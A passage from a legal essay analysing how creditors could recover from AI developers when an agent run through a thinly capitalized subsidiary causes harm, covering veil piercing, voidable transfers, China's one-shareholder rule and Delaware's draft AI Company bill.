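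According to Ramakrishnan, Weil also argues that a negligence plaintiff must identify a missing precaution, so a developer that took every known precaution and still released something unpredictable can't be held liable for negligence. Ramakrishnan points to *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use can itself be negligent. But a court is unlikely to reach that conclusion about a useful agent with a small remaining risk. If P had run the $50,000 test and the fire had happened anyway, the stranger would probably need strict liability to recover.

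Ramakrishnan also argues that Shavell's point about negligence and poor defendants applies to rich developers that could cause a catastrophe. In one of the article's examples, a developer has $5 billion and could cause $200 billion of harm.

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
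| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic measures, because it can lose only $5 billion. Under negligence, if courts accept the advanced measures as reasonable care, the developer would choose those, because it can spend $50 million and owe nothing. But if courts require the comprehensive measures, which cost $200 million, the developer would do better to buy the basic ones and risk its $5 billion. Negligence gives the developer better incentives here than strict liability does, but they are still too weak to make it choose what is best for society.

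Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable, which fits existing doctrine. American courts reserve strict liability mostly for abnormally dangerous activities, don't generally apply it to people who only sell dangerous things, and are reluctant to apply it to anything in common use. Legislatures could go further than courts. Markovic describes proposals by Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre to make developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability for the harm those agents cause.

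Strict liability for developers would make it harder for a parent company that develops AI to use a subsidiary with few assets to avoid liability, because an injured third party could recover from the parent without proving that anyone there was careless. But it would also give the parent a stronger reason to move its engineers and models into a company with as few assets as the subsidiary.

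## When courts make owners pay a company's debts

If the stranger cannot prove that P itself was careless, she can ask a court to pierce the corporate veil, or treat S as P's alter ego, and make P pay the $9.8 million that S could not.

According to Thompson (1991), in *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, whether owners must pay a company's debts is the most litigated issue in corporate law. Legislatures have mostly left the rule to judges, who decide each case on its facts. That makes the results hard to predict, but Thompson suspects that a more precise rule would mainly help owners and their lawyers plan how to avoid liability.

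### The two-part test

The wording of the test differs between states, but courts usually make an owner pay a company's debts only if the two have such a unity of interest and ownership that they are no longer really separate, and if treating them as separate would lead to fraud or injustice.

For the first part, courts weigh several factors. They ask whether the owner mixed its money with the company's, gave the company enough capital, kept proper records and followed the company's own procedures. They also ask whether the two shared offices, managers and employees, and whether the owner made all the company's decisions. No single factor is decisive, and two judges can weigh the same factors differently.

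An unpaid judgment is not enough to meet the second part. Every creditor who tries to pierce the veil has one, as a federal appeals court pointed out in *Sea-Land Services v. Pepper Source* (1991). Courts look for something worse, such as an owner that misled creditors or moved the company's assets out of their reach.

Gevurtz (2025), in *Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil*, reviewed more than 300 decisions in which creditors had won. In about three-quarters of them, the court could rationally have found either that someone deceived the creditors or that the owners improperly removed the company's assets. This suggests veil piercing is more orderly than its reputation. But Gevurtz looked only at successful claims, so the study can't show how often courts refuse to help when an owner has emptied a company.

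The stranger never dealt with S, so nobody deceived her. Her better argument is that P removed S's assets, and she would start with the licence fee, through which S pays P $2.95 million of the $3 million it earns each year.

### Whether too little capital is enough

The best-known case on thin capital is the New York Court of Appeals' *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966). A taxi owned by Seon Cab Corporation ran down John Walkovszky and severely injured him. Seon had two cabs and allegedly carried only the insurance the law required, $10,000 a cab. William Carlton was allegedly a shareholder in ten such companies, which shared their financing, supplies, repairs, employees and garages.

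The court ruled that Walkovszky had not stated a valid claim against Carlton personally. Small assets and minimum insurance were not enough to make Carlton liable, because the same reasoning would apply to thousands of drivers who had each incorporated a single cab. The court said the legislature should raise the insurance minimum if it was too low.

Judge Kenneth Keating dissented. He thought the owners had deliberately kept the companies short of capital and drained their income, knowing that a large fleet was bound to hurt people. He argued that the legislature had set the minimum insurance for owners who could not afford more, and could not have meant to protect a profitable fleet that could. His argument distinguished a company that simply has little money from one whose owners deliberately keep it that way. The majority doubted that a court could tell the difference just from how little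 money a company had.

The majority said Carlton could be liable if he had moved personal money in and out of the companies whenever it suited him. Walkovszky amended his complaint, and the New York Appellate Division let it proceed in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1968), although one of the five judges thought it still lacked the necessary facts. Thin capital therefore does not pierce the veil by itself in New York, but it may do so together with misuse of the company's money, which is a narrower rule than people often take from the case.

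P would rely on *Walkovszky*, though its position is a little worse than Carlton's. S has no insurance, so P can't argue that S bought the amount the legislature thought sufficient. P could still argue that requiring insurance is the legislature's job.

California gives thin capital more weight. *Minton v. Cavaney* (1961), a California Supreme Court case, arose after a girl drowned in a public swimming pool that the Seminole Hot Springs Corporation leased and ran. The company never had any substantial assets. Her parents won $10,000 from it, collected nothing, and sued Cavaney, a lawyer who was its director, secretary and treasurer. The court wrote that owners are personally liable when they provide inadequate capital and actively take part in the business, and it found enough evidence of both.

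The parents still lost their judgment. Cavaney had not controlled the company's defence in the first case, so the court held that his estate could dispute the negligence and the damages again. This is a reason for the stranger to sue S and P together.

*Minton* requires the owner to take an active part, and it is unclear what counts as taking part when an AI runs the company. P built the agent and wrote its instructions, which probably counts. Someone who bought an agent, put it in charge of a company and never looked at it again might argue that they took no part. Cavaney made a similar argument, that he had held his positions only temporarily, as a favour to a client. The court answered that a person can't accept the office of director and disown its duties. A court could well say the same to a director who left every decision to software.

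Delaware is harder for creditors. Its Court of Chancery said in *Wallace v. Wood* (1999) that the company must effectively be a sham that exists only as a vehicle for fraud. Under Delaware law, the injustice must also come from misuse of the company itself, so the stranger could not rely on the fire alone. Thompson found eleven decisions that applied Delaware law, and the creditor lost every one. Eleven is a small sample, and Delaware companies tend to be larger than the ones whose veils courts pierce.

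S is a Delaware company, and a court in another state could well apply Delaware's test, because under a common rule the law of the state where a company was formed governs whether its owners owe its debts. Some states have applied their own law to protect their residents. Thompson notes that a claimant may prefer a judge from a state where piercing is more common, even if her state would apply Delaware's test, because every version of the test leaves the judge a lot of discretion.

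States can differ more in how they treat people who signed a contract with the company. A Texas statute requires most of them to prove actual fraud for the owner's direct personal benefit. SMU's *Texas Business Court Rejects Delaware-Style Veil Piercing, Enforces Texas' Statutory Standard* reports that a judge applied the statute strictly in a dispute over a $29 million deal, dismissing the veil-piercing claim but letting a separate fraud claim continue. The stranger would not face that requirement because she had no contract with S.

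### How often courts pierce the veil

Thompson collected 1,583 reported American decisions from before 1986. Creditors and other claimants won about 40 percent of them.

| Type of case | Decisions | Veil pierced |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,583 | 40.18% |
| Contract claims | 779 | 41.98% |
| Tort claims | 226 | 30.97% |
| Company with one individual shareholder | 276 | 49.64% |
| Claim against a subsidiary's parent | 386 | 36.79% |
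| Public company | 9 | 0% |

The lower rate for tort claims surprised Thompson because tort victims had no chance to protect themselves. The rate was lower partly because about two-thirds of the tort cases were against owners that were themselves corporations, which courts held liable less often than individuals. Contract cases also involved misrepresentation more often, but contract claimants still did better when Thompson excluded the misrepresentation cases.

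*Veil-Piercing* (Oh, 2010) found the opposite in 2,908 decisions dating from 1658 to 2006. It counted fraud claims separately instead of dividing them between contract and tort. Counted this way, tort claims succeeded 52.94 percent of the time and contract claims 45.90 percent, according to *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* (2015). A third possibility is that judges apply the same test more leniently when the claimant is an accident victim. *Piercing the Corporate Veil by Tort Creditors* concludes that courts tend to use one test for tort and contract claims but weigh its factors differently.

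Studies also differ on how often courts make owners pay overall. *Alter Ego Piercing the Mists of Metaphor*, a guide by the law firm FBT Gibbons, gives a rate of 48.51 percent for Oh's study and 31.86 percent for a 2010 study by John Matheson. Some of the variation comes from how each study chose its cases. *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* combined 198 decisions from 2006 to 2014 with earlier samples and found no significant downward trend since 1985.

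Thompson and Oh agree that courts pierce more readily to reach individuals than to reach parent companies. Economic arguments support roughly the opposite pattern, since limited liability does less good inside a corporate group. The courts' pattern also hurts claimants, including strangers, where they have the most to gain, because claims against large parent companies offer some of the biggest potential payoffs, as Matheson (2009) observes in *The Modern Law of Corporate Groups*.

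The record is clearest for public companies. If P had thousands of shareholders and could not pay, the stranger would have almost no chance of making the shareholders pay through veil piercing, and holding them liable would take a new statute.

None of these rates measures the chance that P will have to pay. Suppose a thousand people have unpaid claims against thinly capitalized subsidiaries. Lawyers tell 700 of them that a claim against the parent is hopeless, 200 settle, and 100 go to a reported decision, where 40 win. The success rate in the law reports is then 40 percent, even though only 4 percent of the thousand win in court.

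Settlement can also distort the comparisons. If owners believe that thin capital will lose them the case, they will settle the worst of those cases, and thin capital will look less important in the reported decisions than it is. Georgakopoulos's *Bankruptcy Veil-piercing* discusses George Priest and Benjamin Klein's hypothesis that the two sides settle the easy cases and litigate the close ones, which pushes the success rate toward 50 percent whatever the legal rule. Shavell replied that, in theory, almost any rate is possible. On either view, a rate near 40 percent is weak evidence of how strict the rule is.

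Counting methods can also understate what claimants win. *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* counted a case as a loss for the claimant if the court dismissed the claim early, but left the case out if the court let the claim go ahead. By that method, the 1966 decision against Walkovszky would count as a loss, and the 1968 decision in his favour would not count at all. Yet defendants who fail to get a claim dismissed often settle, so claimants may be paid in the cases left out.

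### The factors applied to S and P

Thompson also recorded the reasons judges gave. The last column below shows how often courts pierced the veil when they said a factor was present.

| Factor | S and P | Veil pierced |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | No, because the stranger never dealt with S | 94% |
| Intertwined money and affairs | Depends on the licence fee and bank transfers | 86% |
| Shared business activity | Probably, since S only runs P's agent | 81% |
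| Too little capital | Yes, $200,000 against a possible $10 million loss | 73% |
| Neglected formalities | No, if the agent keeps good records | 67% |
| Control by the owner | Yes, P supplies and instructs the agent | 57% |
| Shared officers | Depends on whom P appoints | 50% |

These percentages probably overstate the factors' influence, because a judge who has decided to pierce the veil has every reason to list whatever supports the decision. Courts that called a company its owner's "alter ego" pierced the veil 96 percent of the time, but judges mostly use that phrase to state their conclusion.

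Control has one of the lowest success rates for claimants, presumably because nearly every parent controls its subsidiary, so P's control over S is weaker evidence than it looks. Thin capital is stronger evidence, though courts rarely had to consider it in cases like hers. Only 12 of Thompson's 226 tort decisions said that the company had too little capital, and the claimant won nine of those 12.

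An AI agent could leave her without the evidence that creditors often find first. In a small company run by people, the owner may forget to hold meetings, pay a personal bill from the company's account, or fail to write down a loan. An agent can produce minutes for every decision, keep S's bank account separate and record each payment to P, at almost no cost. It may do this badly, as Luna's forgotten attendance policy showed, but P could set up software to check the records.

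A plaintiff's inability to show that S neglected formalities matters less than it might seem, because S is an LLC and the law requires few formalities of LLCs. *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* quotes a bankruptcy court that puts "somewhat less emphasis" on formalities for that reason. Under California's LLC statute, courts may not count missing meetings against the owners unless the company's own documents require meetings. Even among corporations, judges mentioned neglected formalities in only 8 of the 70 tort cases in which they pierced the veil. A court might also give little weight to flawless minutes if nobody attended the meetings.

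Separate accounts protect P more, because mixed money has one of the highest rates in the table. But they only show where the money went. If S's ledger records that the agent sent every dollar above $200,000 to P each night, the stranger has a complete list of the payments she needs to challenge. The agent's instructions would show who told it to make them. A careless human manager might have left her much less evidence.

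Once the questions about formalities and separate accounts are settled, the remaining dispute is about how much capital S had and why. P would say that S was a new venture and had $200,000 because that covered its bills. The stranger would look for the document in which someone chose that figure. A budget based on S's expected costs would help P. It would help the stranger a great deal to find a memo in which someone wrote that S should never hold enough to be worth suing, or proof that unrelated customers pay P far less than S does for the same licence.

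On the facts so far, she would probably lose under Delaware's test. She would have a reasonable case in California, and a good one if she could prove that the fee was inflated. Delaware's draft bill for AI-managed companies would set a minimum amount of capital in advance, and a rule like that could spare her much of this argument.

### When the company has no owner

Once P gives up its membership in S, a court that pierces S's veil has no obvious owner to hold liable. If S and a sister company own each other, piercing S's veil reaches only the sister company. In *From Slaves to Synths*, Chesterman (2026) worries that a similar gap would arise if the law gave AI systems their own liability shield, because engineers and developers could build autonomous systems and then disclaim control over them.

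Courts have some experience with ownerless companies from cases about nonprofit corporations, but those cases have not produced a clear rule. Pumphrey (2022) describes veil piercing of nonprofits as an open question in Texas, which had about 170,000 such organizations.

California's cases help the stranger more. In *Minton*, the company never issued any shares, so Cavaney was not formally an owner. But he was due to receive one of the first three shares, and the court treated him as an "equitable owner", someone with the benefits of ownership but not the title. In *Automotriz v. Resnick* (1957), the California Supreme Court quoted an earlier decision's statement that a company without shareholders may exist merely to serve someone else's interests. The lack of shareholders was evidence of this, but not proof by itself.

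P would be exposed to that argument as long as it collected nearly all of S's profit. P would be much safer if S had its own copy of the model, paid P nothing and kept what it earned. Nobody would then have the benefits of ownership, and the stranger could take only what S had saved.

A claim based on control would avoid the ownership problem. *Walkovszky* describes an earlier New York case, *Mangan v. Terminal Transportation System*, in which a passer-by was in much the same position as the stranger. The passer-by was injured by the careless driver of a cab that belonged to one of four small companies. Terminal held no shares in any of them, although mostly the same people owned all five businesses. But its name was on the cabs, and it inspected, repaired and dispatched them. The court made Terminal pay because the small companies were just a means of carrying on Terminal's business without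 its liabilities.

An AI developer can have the same role that Terminal had in *Mangan*. If S's agent carries P's name, and P updates it, monitors it and sends it customers, the stranger could argue that S is only a means of running P's business. P could not defeat that argument just by showing that it owns no shares in S. But the overlapping ownership in *Mangan* may have mattered to the court, and a software supplier that updates its product for thousands of unrelated customers is not running their businesses.

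Enterprise liability extends the same idea by treating several companies as one business and making each liable for the others' debts. The majority in *Walkovszky* accepted that Carlton's ten companies might owe each other's debts this way, even though Carlton himself did not. For the stranger, this could be nearly as good as making P itself pay. If P had divided its agents among a hundred companies with $200,000 each, the group would have $20 million, enough to pay her $10 million in full. If P had put its model, its computing contracts and its agent into three companies, treating them as one would make the entire $500 million available to pay her.

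American courts apply enterprise liability unevenly. The Texas Supreme Court rejected a broad version in *SSP Partners v. Gladstrong Investments* (2008), holding that shared names, offices, employees and accounts don't by themselves make companies liable for each other. LoPucki's doubt about where courts would stop applies here too, because P's agent also depends on chip makers and cloud providers.

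Other countries go further. Germany, for example, tends to treat a subsidiary as part of its group, according to *Towards a Legal Theory of the Firm* (Belenzon, Lee and Patacconi, 2018). *Managing risk in corporate groups* (2023), by the same economists, argues that groups put more of their units into separate subsidiaries where enterprise liability is weak. That fits the idea that companies choose their structure in response to the liability rule, although countries also differ in tax, regulation and much else that affects how many subsidiaries a group has.

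### Recovering money the company has paid out

The stranger could also try to recover particular payments that S made, without asking the court to pierce the veil. These claims depend on who received the money, so they work against P whether or not it still owns S. They recover at most what S paid out.

Suppose S has saved $3.2 million. On 1 March 2027 it pays P a dividend of $3 million and keeps $200,000. The fire happens exactly a year later.

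She might first try the rule on unlawful distributions. Delaware forbids an LLC to pay its members if the payment would leave it with debts greater than its assets, and a member that knowingly takes such a payment has to return it. Let's say that after paying P, S had $200,000 left and owed only $50,000 in bills. If a court counted the possible fire as a debt at all, it would probably multiply the $10 million by the 1 percent chance of a fire that year and get $100,000. S's assets would still exceed its debts by $50,000, so the payment was lawful. Even if it had been unlawful, P would owe the money to S, not to her, so she would need a bankruptcy trustee, or someone else who could act for S, to claim it.

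The law of voidable transfers gives her a better chance. Most states have adopted the current or an older version of a uniform act that gives creditors two main kinds of claim.

One kind depends on intent. A court can undo a transfer that a company made to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors, including people who became creditors later. Few companies admit to this intent, so courts look for signs of it, such as a payment to an insider, a concealed payment, or a transfer of nearly everything the company had. P is an insider, and S paid out 94 percent of its money. If she also had a message in which someone at P wrote "get the cash out before something goes wrong," she would probably win.

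The other kind covers a company that gave something away without getting reasonably equivalent value in return and was left with unreasonably few assets for its business, even if it had no bad intent. S got nothing for the dividend, so the argument would be over whether $200,000 was unreasonably little. Courts usually ask whether the company could foreseeably keep operating and pay its ordinary bills, and S could. She would have to persuade the court that a business whose work could burn down a warehouse also needs money or insurance to cover fires.

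If she wins, she can recover the $3 million. With S's $200,000, she would have $3.2 million, and $6.8 million would remain unpaid. If the court had pierced the veil, she would have recovered the full $10 million.

Her chances would be much better if S had paid P the week after the fire. She would already have been a creditor by then, even though she had not yet sued, so she would need to show only that S was insolvent and did not get fair value in return. S was plainly insolvent, because it had $3.2 million of assets against a $10 million claim. A reviewer who knows of an accident should therefore look at every payment to the parent since the day it happened.

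The form of the payment matters too. If S had paid the $3 million as a licence fee, P could argue that S got fair value. Suppose a fair fee would have been $1 million. P could probably keep that much if it had acted in good faith, and the stranger could recover up to $2 million.

| Claim | Usual deadline | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful distribution by a Delaware LLC | 3 years after the payment | 1 March 2030 |
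| Voidable transfer without fair value | 4 years after the transfer | 1 March 2031 |
| Voidable transfer with intent to defraud creditors | The same 4 years, or 1 year after she could reasonably have discovered it, if later | 1 March 2031 or later |

These deadlines run from the payment, not the fire, and she has already lost a year of each when the fire happens. A negligence case over a $10 million loss could easily take three years, so she should bring both claims at once instead of waiting for a judgment against S. P might also argue that Delaware's three-year limit covers every claim to recover a distribution, since the statute refers to other laws as well as its own. If S goes bankrupt, a trustee can use federal law to undo transfers made in the two years before the filing, or use the state's longer period. The trustee would then divide the recovered money among all of S's creditors.

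The deadlines favour an owner that takes money out steadily over many years. P collected $29.5 million in fees over ten years, but only the $11.8 million from the last four years would normally be open to challenge. The deadlines also favour a founder that leaves. If P empties S and gives up its membership, and the agent then causes no accident for five years, a claim over the old payments will usually be too late unless P hid them.

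P might instead abandon S after the fire and carry on through a new company, N. A company that buys another's assets doesn't normally take on its debts. Courts make exceptions, known as successor liability, if the buyer agrees to pay the debts, the deal amounts to a merger, the new company is a continuation of the old one, or the purpose was to escape liability. If N has the same owner, customers and agent as S, it looks like a continuation. The stranger could then collect from N's future earnings, and her deadline for suing N would generally be the same as for her original injury claim.

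This is harder to prove for software than for a factory. A factory owner has to move the machines, and a court can see that the new company has them. P can license another copy of the agent to N while S keeps its own, and let S's customers sign up with N on their own. Nothing has left S, so P would argue that there is no transfer to undo and that N did not succeed to S's business. The stranger would need evidence of what N took over, such as customer lists, stored data, the agent's memory of past work or the old web address.

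### China's rule for companies with one shareholder

In an American court, someone who wants a parent company to pay its subsidiary's debts has to prove that the two were not really separate, and the parent has most of the evidence. China's Company Law reverses the burden of proof for a company with a single shareholder. The shareholder has to prove that the company's property is separate from its own, and is jointly liable for the company's debts if it can't.

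The rule has become more important because Chinese local governments are promoting one-person companies that rely on AI. Legal Theory Blog's *Liu on the Legal Status of AI-Empowered One-Person Companies* (2026) presents an article on them by Junhai Liu, a law professor at Renmin University. Liu points out that some official documents use the term to include sole proprietorships, whose owners have unlimited liability whatever the business is called. Liu therefore wants courts to use registration records, contracts, flows of money and control of the algorithms to identify the type of business before they ask whether a shareholder has kept the company's property separate from their own.

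Liu argues that using AI changes neither the type of company nor who is responsible. The company that deploys the system and benefits from it should normally answer for what the system does, and an AI can't be the shareholder or director who takes the blame. Liu also proposes that companies keep linked records of their finances, their algorithms and who had authority over each decision, and that a human confirm important matters.

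The Chinese rule would save the stranger a good deal of work, because P would have to produce S's accounts and explain its payments, and she would win if P couldn't. The rule is hardest on an owner who runs the company with an AI assistant and pays for everything from one account. It would affect P much less, because an agent that keeps perfect books would give P the evidence it needs to meet its burden, and S could be completely separate from P and still have only $200,000.

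P could also avoid the one-shareholder rule by giving a second shareholder 1 percent of S. The burden of proof would then return to the stranger, who would need the law's other provisions. Since July 2024, one of them has made companies under common control jointly liable for each other's debts if their shareholder abuses their separateness to avoid paying creditors and seriously harms those creditors. This statutory form of enterprise liability would work better than the one-shareholder rule against a business split among a hundred small companies, though the stranger would still have to prove the abuse.

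## What the Delaware and Argentine proposals for AI-managed companies would change

American courts usually decide whether a company had enough capital after someone has been hurt. The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026, draft of 2 June), would set a minimum amount of capital in advance for a new kind of entity, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). An AI agent would manage the AIC day to day, and the company could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Each AIC would have a single owner, called its member.

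The bill follows a 2025 joint resolution supporting an AI sandbox, a programme that lets companies test something new under supervision with some rules waived. The Delaware Department of State's *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025) acknowledged that the sandbox would need legislation. According to Government Technology, the state's AI commission wanted to start with corporate governance because so many corporations are incorporated in Delaware.

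AICs would operate only inside the sandbox. To form one, a Delaware company would apply to a committee that includes the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice. The company could ask for exemptions from particular Delaware laws and licensing rules, and the agency in charge of each law or rule could refuse. Criminal and consumer protection law would still apply. A test could last up to two years, and the sandbox would close after 30 months.

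An AIC could do any lawful business except banking. Spotlight Delaware asked the principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether that included a small nuclear power plant. He answered "fair enough", but did not believe a company would actually do it. The statute's wording would not exclude very dangerous businesses, so the committee would have to keep them out.

### How much capital an AIC needs

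Under the draft, an AIC is "adequately capitalized" if it meets five conditions (§ 81-102). It must be able to stay in business, pay its debts as they come due, and have sufficient capital for its businesses. Its total assets must exceed its liabilities plus a minimum capital amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or safe short-term securities.

The Secretary of State sets the minimum. The draft does not specify an amount or a method for choosing one, and it does not require the minimum to rise with the danger of the business. An AIC that writes advertisements could have the same minimum as one that runs industrial equipment.

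Suppose the minimum is $250,000, and P sets up S as an AIC instead of an LLC. P puts in $260,000 in cash, which is $60,000 more than S had before. S has no debts, so it passes both numerical tests.

The condition about sufficient capital could matter more than the minimum. If it requires enough to cover the accidents a business could foreseeably cause, $260,000 is far too little for an agent that could burn down a $10 million warehouse. If it requires only enough to pay suppliers and keep operating, $260,000 is plenty. Courts usually read similar words in voidable transfer law the second, narrower way, so P has the stronger argument.

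The cash requirement also has a smaller gap. Pledged bank accounts don't count as cash, so S can't pass by counting deposits that a lender can claim first. But the draft doesn't exclude pledged securities. S could borrow $250,000, buy Treasury bills with it, pledge them to the lender, and spend its own $260,000 on software from a sister company. On paper, S would have $510,000 of assets against $250,000 of debt, and would pass. After an accident, the lender would take the Treasury bills, and the software might sell for almost nothing.

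### When the member would have to pay

The draft gives the member the same basic protection as an ordinary LLC's owner (§ 81-303) and adds another. If S was adequately capitalized when it caused the harm, the stranger cannot make P pay solely by arguing that S was P's instrument or agent. That would defeat two of her main arguments, however closely P controlled S, whereas courts applying existing law treat thin capital as one factor among many. The draft also makes Delaware law govern a member's liability. If a California court followed that clause, she could be worse off than if S had been an ordinary LLC with less money.

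Even with an adequately capitalized AIC, P would be liable if it used S for fraud or a willful violation of law, or if it let S do business that P knew or should have known was outside S's stated purpose. The draft defines "willful" broadly enough to include someone who only should have known that the conduct was of a prohibited kind. But a fire caused by ordinary carelessness probably would not count as a violation of law. P also writes S's statement of purpose, so it can include the equipment work in advance.

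The stranger could still bring her best claim, that P carelessly skipped the $50,000 test, because the draft leaves P liable under other law for its own conduct (§ 81-302).

The bill's supporters describe the shield as more conditional than it is. John Nay, who runs the AI compliance firm Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, write in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026) that the member loses its protection if it fails to capitalize the company. Under the draft, however, a member that undercapitalizes the company loses only its extra protection against the instrument and agency arguments, and the stranger would still have to win one of them.

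### The $10 million loss under the draft

Suppose the fire destroys the warehouse and the stranger wins a $10 million judgment against S. The draft supports two different answers to whether P must pay what S cannot.

P would argue that the shield holds because a member doesn't owe the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" just for being the member, and because S had enough capital on the day of the fire. She would collect $260,000, less her costs, and $9.74 million would go unpaid.

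The stranger would rely on the duty to add capital (§§ 81-402 and 81-403). A member must make further contributions "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and a creditor may enforce that duty. Her $10 million judgment is one of S's liabilities, so S now needs more than $10.25 million in assets to cover it and the $250,000 minimum. S has $260,000, so P would owe it just over $9.99 million. With that money, S could pay her in full.

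She might not have to wait for the judgment, because the test also counts contingent liabilities. If S had a 60 percent chance of losing her lawsuit, an accountant might value the claim at $6 million while it was still pending.

Her reading fits the word "keep", and the draft doesn't limit enforcement of the duty to creditors who lent money. She could also argue that P's liability comes from a specific duty to contribute, not solely from being a member. P would answer that only members have this duty, so enforcing it would impose the same liability that the draft rules out.

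Other parts of the draft give P's position some support. The extra protection depends on S's capital at the time of the act, and that timing would hardly matter if P had to replenish S's capital after every accident. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield was the incentive to join the sandbox and compared an AIC to "any limited liability company". P could also dissolve S after the fire. The draft limits a member's total liability for claims against a dissolved AIC to the assets the member received after dissolution (§ 81-604), so if P received nothing, it would argue that it owed nothing.

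A Delaware court would probably rule for P, perhaps by limiting the duty to shortfalls that existed before the accident. Under that limit, if S had held only $100,000 on the day of the fire, she could make P add about $150,000. But her reading is plausible enough that P might pay a substantial settlement to avoid litigating it. The General Assembly could resolve the question by adding one sentence, and anyone drafting a similar law should include it.

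Even if the stranger's reading won, P could avoid most of the cost by putting another company between itself and S. The draft lets an LLC be the member, and the first member of any AIC in the sandbox would have to be an entity, because only entities can apply. Suppose P forms an LLC, H, with $300,000 in assets, and H becomes S's member. H would owe the $9.99 million, pay $300,000 and go bankrupt. P would have the ordinary limited liability of an LLC's owner.

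| Arrangement | Stranger receives | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| S is an ordinary LLC with $200,000 | $200,000 | $9.8 million |
| S is an AIC, and the shield holds | $260,000 | $9.74 million |
| S is an AIC, and P must restore its capital | $10 million | Nothing |
| S is an AIC, and H must restore its capital | $560,000 | $9.44 million |

Applicants must also prove that they are adequately capitalized. That would help only a little, because the draft defines adequate capitalization for an AIC and sets no separate minimum for a member, and it doesn't expressly require H to keep its money after the committee admits it. The committee can attach conditions to an approval, so it could require P to guarantee H's duty to add capital. Without that guarantee, the duty is worth only as much as H owns.

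P might also try to transfer S to H after the fire. The new member takes on all the old member's obligations, but the draft does not make clear whether the old member still owes them.

If the shield holds, the minimum does little to make S safer. Under a negligence rule, the test would still cost $50,000 but would save S about $2,600 a year in expected payments, up from $2,000 when S had $200,000.

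### Taking money out

An AIC may not pay its member a distribution that would leave the company without adequate capital (§ 81-407). This is stricter than the ordinary Delaware rule, which bars a distribution only if the LLC's debts would then exceed its assets. But P could still take everything above the required amount. If S saved $3.26 million, it could pay P $3 million the day before the fire and keep $260,000, as long as a court accepted that as adequate capital.

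The draft defines a distribution as any transfer of property from the AIC to its member. Read literally, this includes the $2.95 million annual licence fee that P charges S, so the fee would be unlawful in any year when paying it left S short of capital. This would block one of the easiest ways to move money out of a subsidiary. The drafters may not have intended that result, since the definition would also cover a fair price for real services. P could avoid the restriction by having a sister company own the model and collect the fee.

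A member that knowingly takes an improper distribution must pay back the excess, but the money is owed to S, and only the member can sue in S's name, so P would have to sue itself. The draft gives creditors a direct right over contributions but not over improper distributions. The stranger could still use the right over contributions by arguing that the payment left a shortfall for P to fill. She could also rely on voidable transfer law or ask the Court of Chancery for a receiver.

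The proposal's reimbursement clause could also work against her. An AIC must reimburse its member for costs and liabilities that the member incurs in lawsuits because of its role as member (§ 81-704). The exceptions cover improper distributions and breaches of the member's duties of loyalty and care, but not a failure to add capital. If a court ordered P to contribute $9.99 million, P could claim that S owed it the same amount back. A court would presumably reject this claim because it would make the duty to add capital pointless, but the drafters could rule it out by adding an exception for failure to add capital.

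### What the agent is presumed to know

Knowledge and intent are hard to prove when software makes the decisions. Markovic describes a warning from Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, who study what they call machine corporations. They warn that guilt often depends on what a company's employees intended, but an AI-run company's intent may lie in millions or billions of documents of reasoning logs.

Delaware's draft sensibly addresses part of this by presuming that both the agent and the AIC know any fact the agent holds or can derive from its training and abilities (§ 81-103). It also presumes that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. If S's agent had learned a manufacturer's warning about overheating, S would have to prove that the agent did not know it.

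The presumptions could help the stranger most if the agent tricked her out of $10 million, since negligence claims for purely financial losses usually fail. To prove fraud, she would need to show that S knew its statement was false and meant her to rely on it, and the presumptions would supply much of that proof.

But they apply to the agent and the AIC, not to the member. Her case would be stronger against the company, which has $260,000, but not against P, unless P had used S to commit the fraud. The presumption of intent could even cost her money, because liability policies commonly exclude harm that the insured expected or intended, and S's insurer might refuse to pay on that basis.

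### An AIC must have an owner

The draft blocks both ownerless structures that Bayern describes. An AIC dissolves as soon as it has no member (§ 81-601), and its operating agreement cannot change that rule, so P could not write in a grace period of a thousand years. An AIC can have only one member (§ 81-401), and one AIC may not be the member of another (§ 81-201), so two AICs cannot own each other.

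These rules cover only the first level of ownership. S's member could be H, one of two ordinary LLCs that own each other. S would then have a member, as the law requires, but no human would own any of the companies. The committee would probably reject such an application if it noticed, and the LLC statute might not allow two LLCs to own each other anyway. It would be safer to require a human or a public company at the top of the ownership chain.

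P could also ignore the new law, because the bill leaves Delaware's LLC statute unchanged. P could keep running its agent through an LLC with $200,000, or with nothing, or try to leave the LLC without a member. A company that wants to hold as little as possible would have no reason to accept a minimum voluntarily. The sandbox would mostly attract companies that want an exemption from some regulation, or certainty that an AI may legally manage a business.

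An AIC must also tell its registered agent the name of a member representative, a human who acts for the member. A court could contact the representative, but the draft does not make that person responsible for the AIC's acts. If P owned H and H owned S, the representative could be a junior employee. Markovic reports that Hoel and Aguirre think every company needs a named person who actually controls it and answers for its conduct.

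### People who never dealt with the AIC

An AIC may test its product only with "counterparties", which the draft defines as companies and other entities, not individuals. This would protect consumers, since they could not be customers during the trial. Before dealing with a counterparty, the AIC must disclose who its member is, that the liability shield applies, that the state doesn't endorse the test, and how to complain.

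The stranger would get no disclosure, though a warning would not have helped her much because she had no way to avoid the fire. The bigger problem is that the draft's approval standard requires only that the plan protect counterparties if the test fails, even though an applicant must describe the risks to people who aren't counterparties. The committee could reject a plan that endangers bystanders, but the standard does not require it to.

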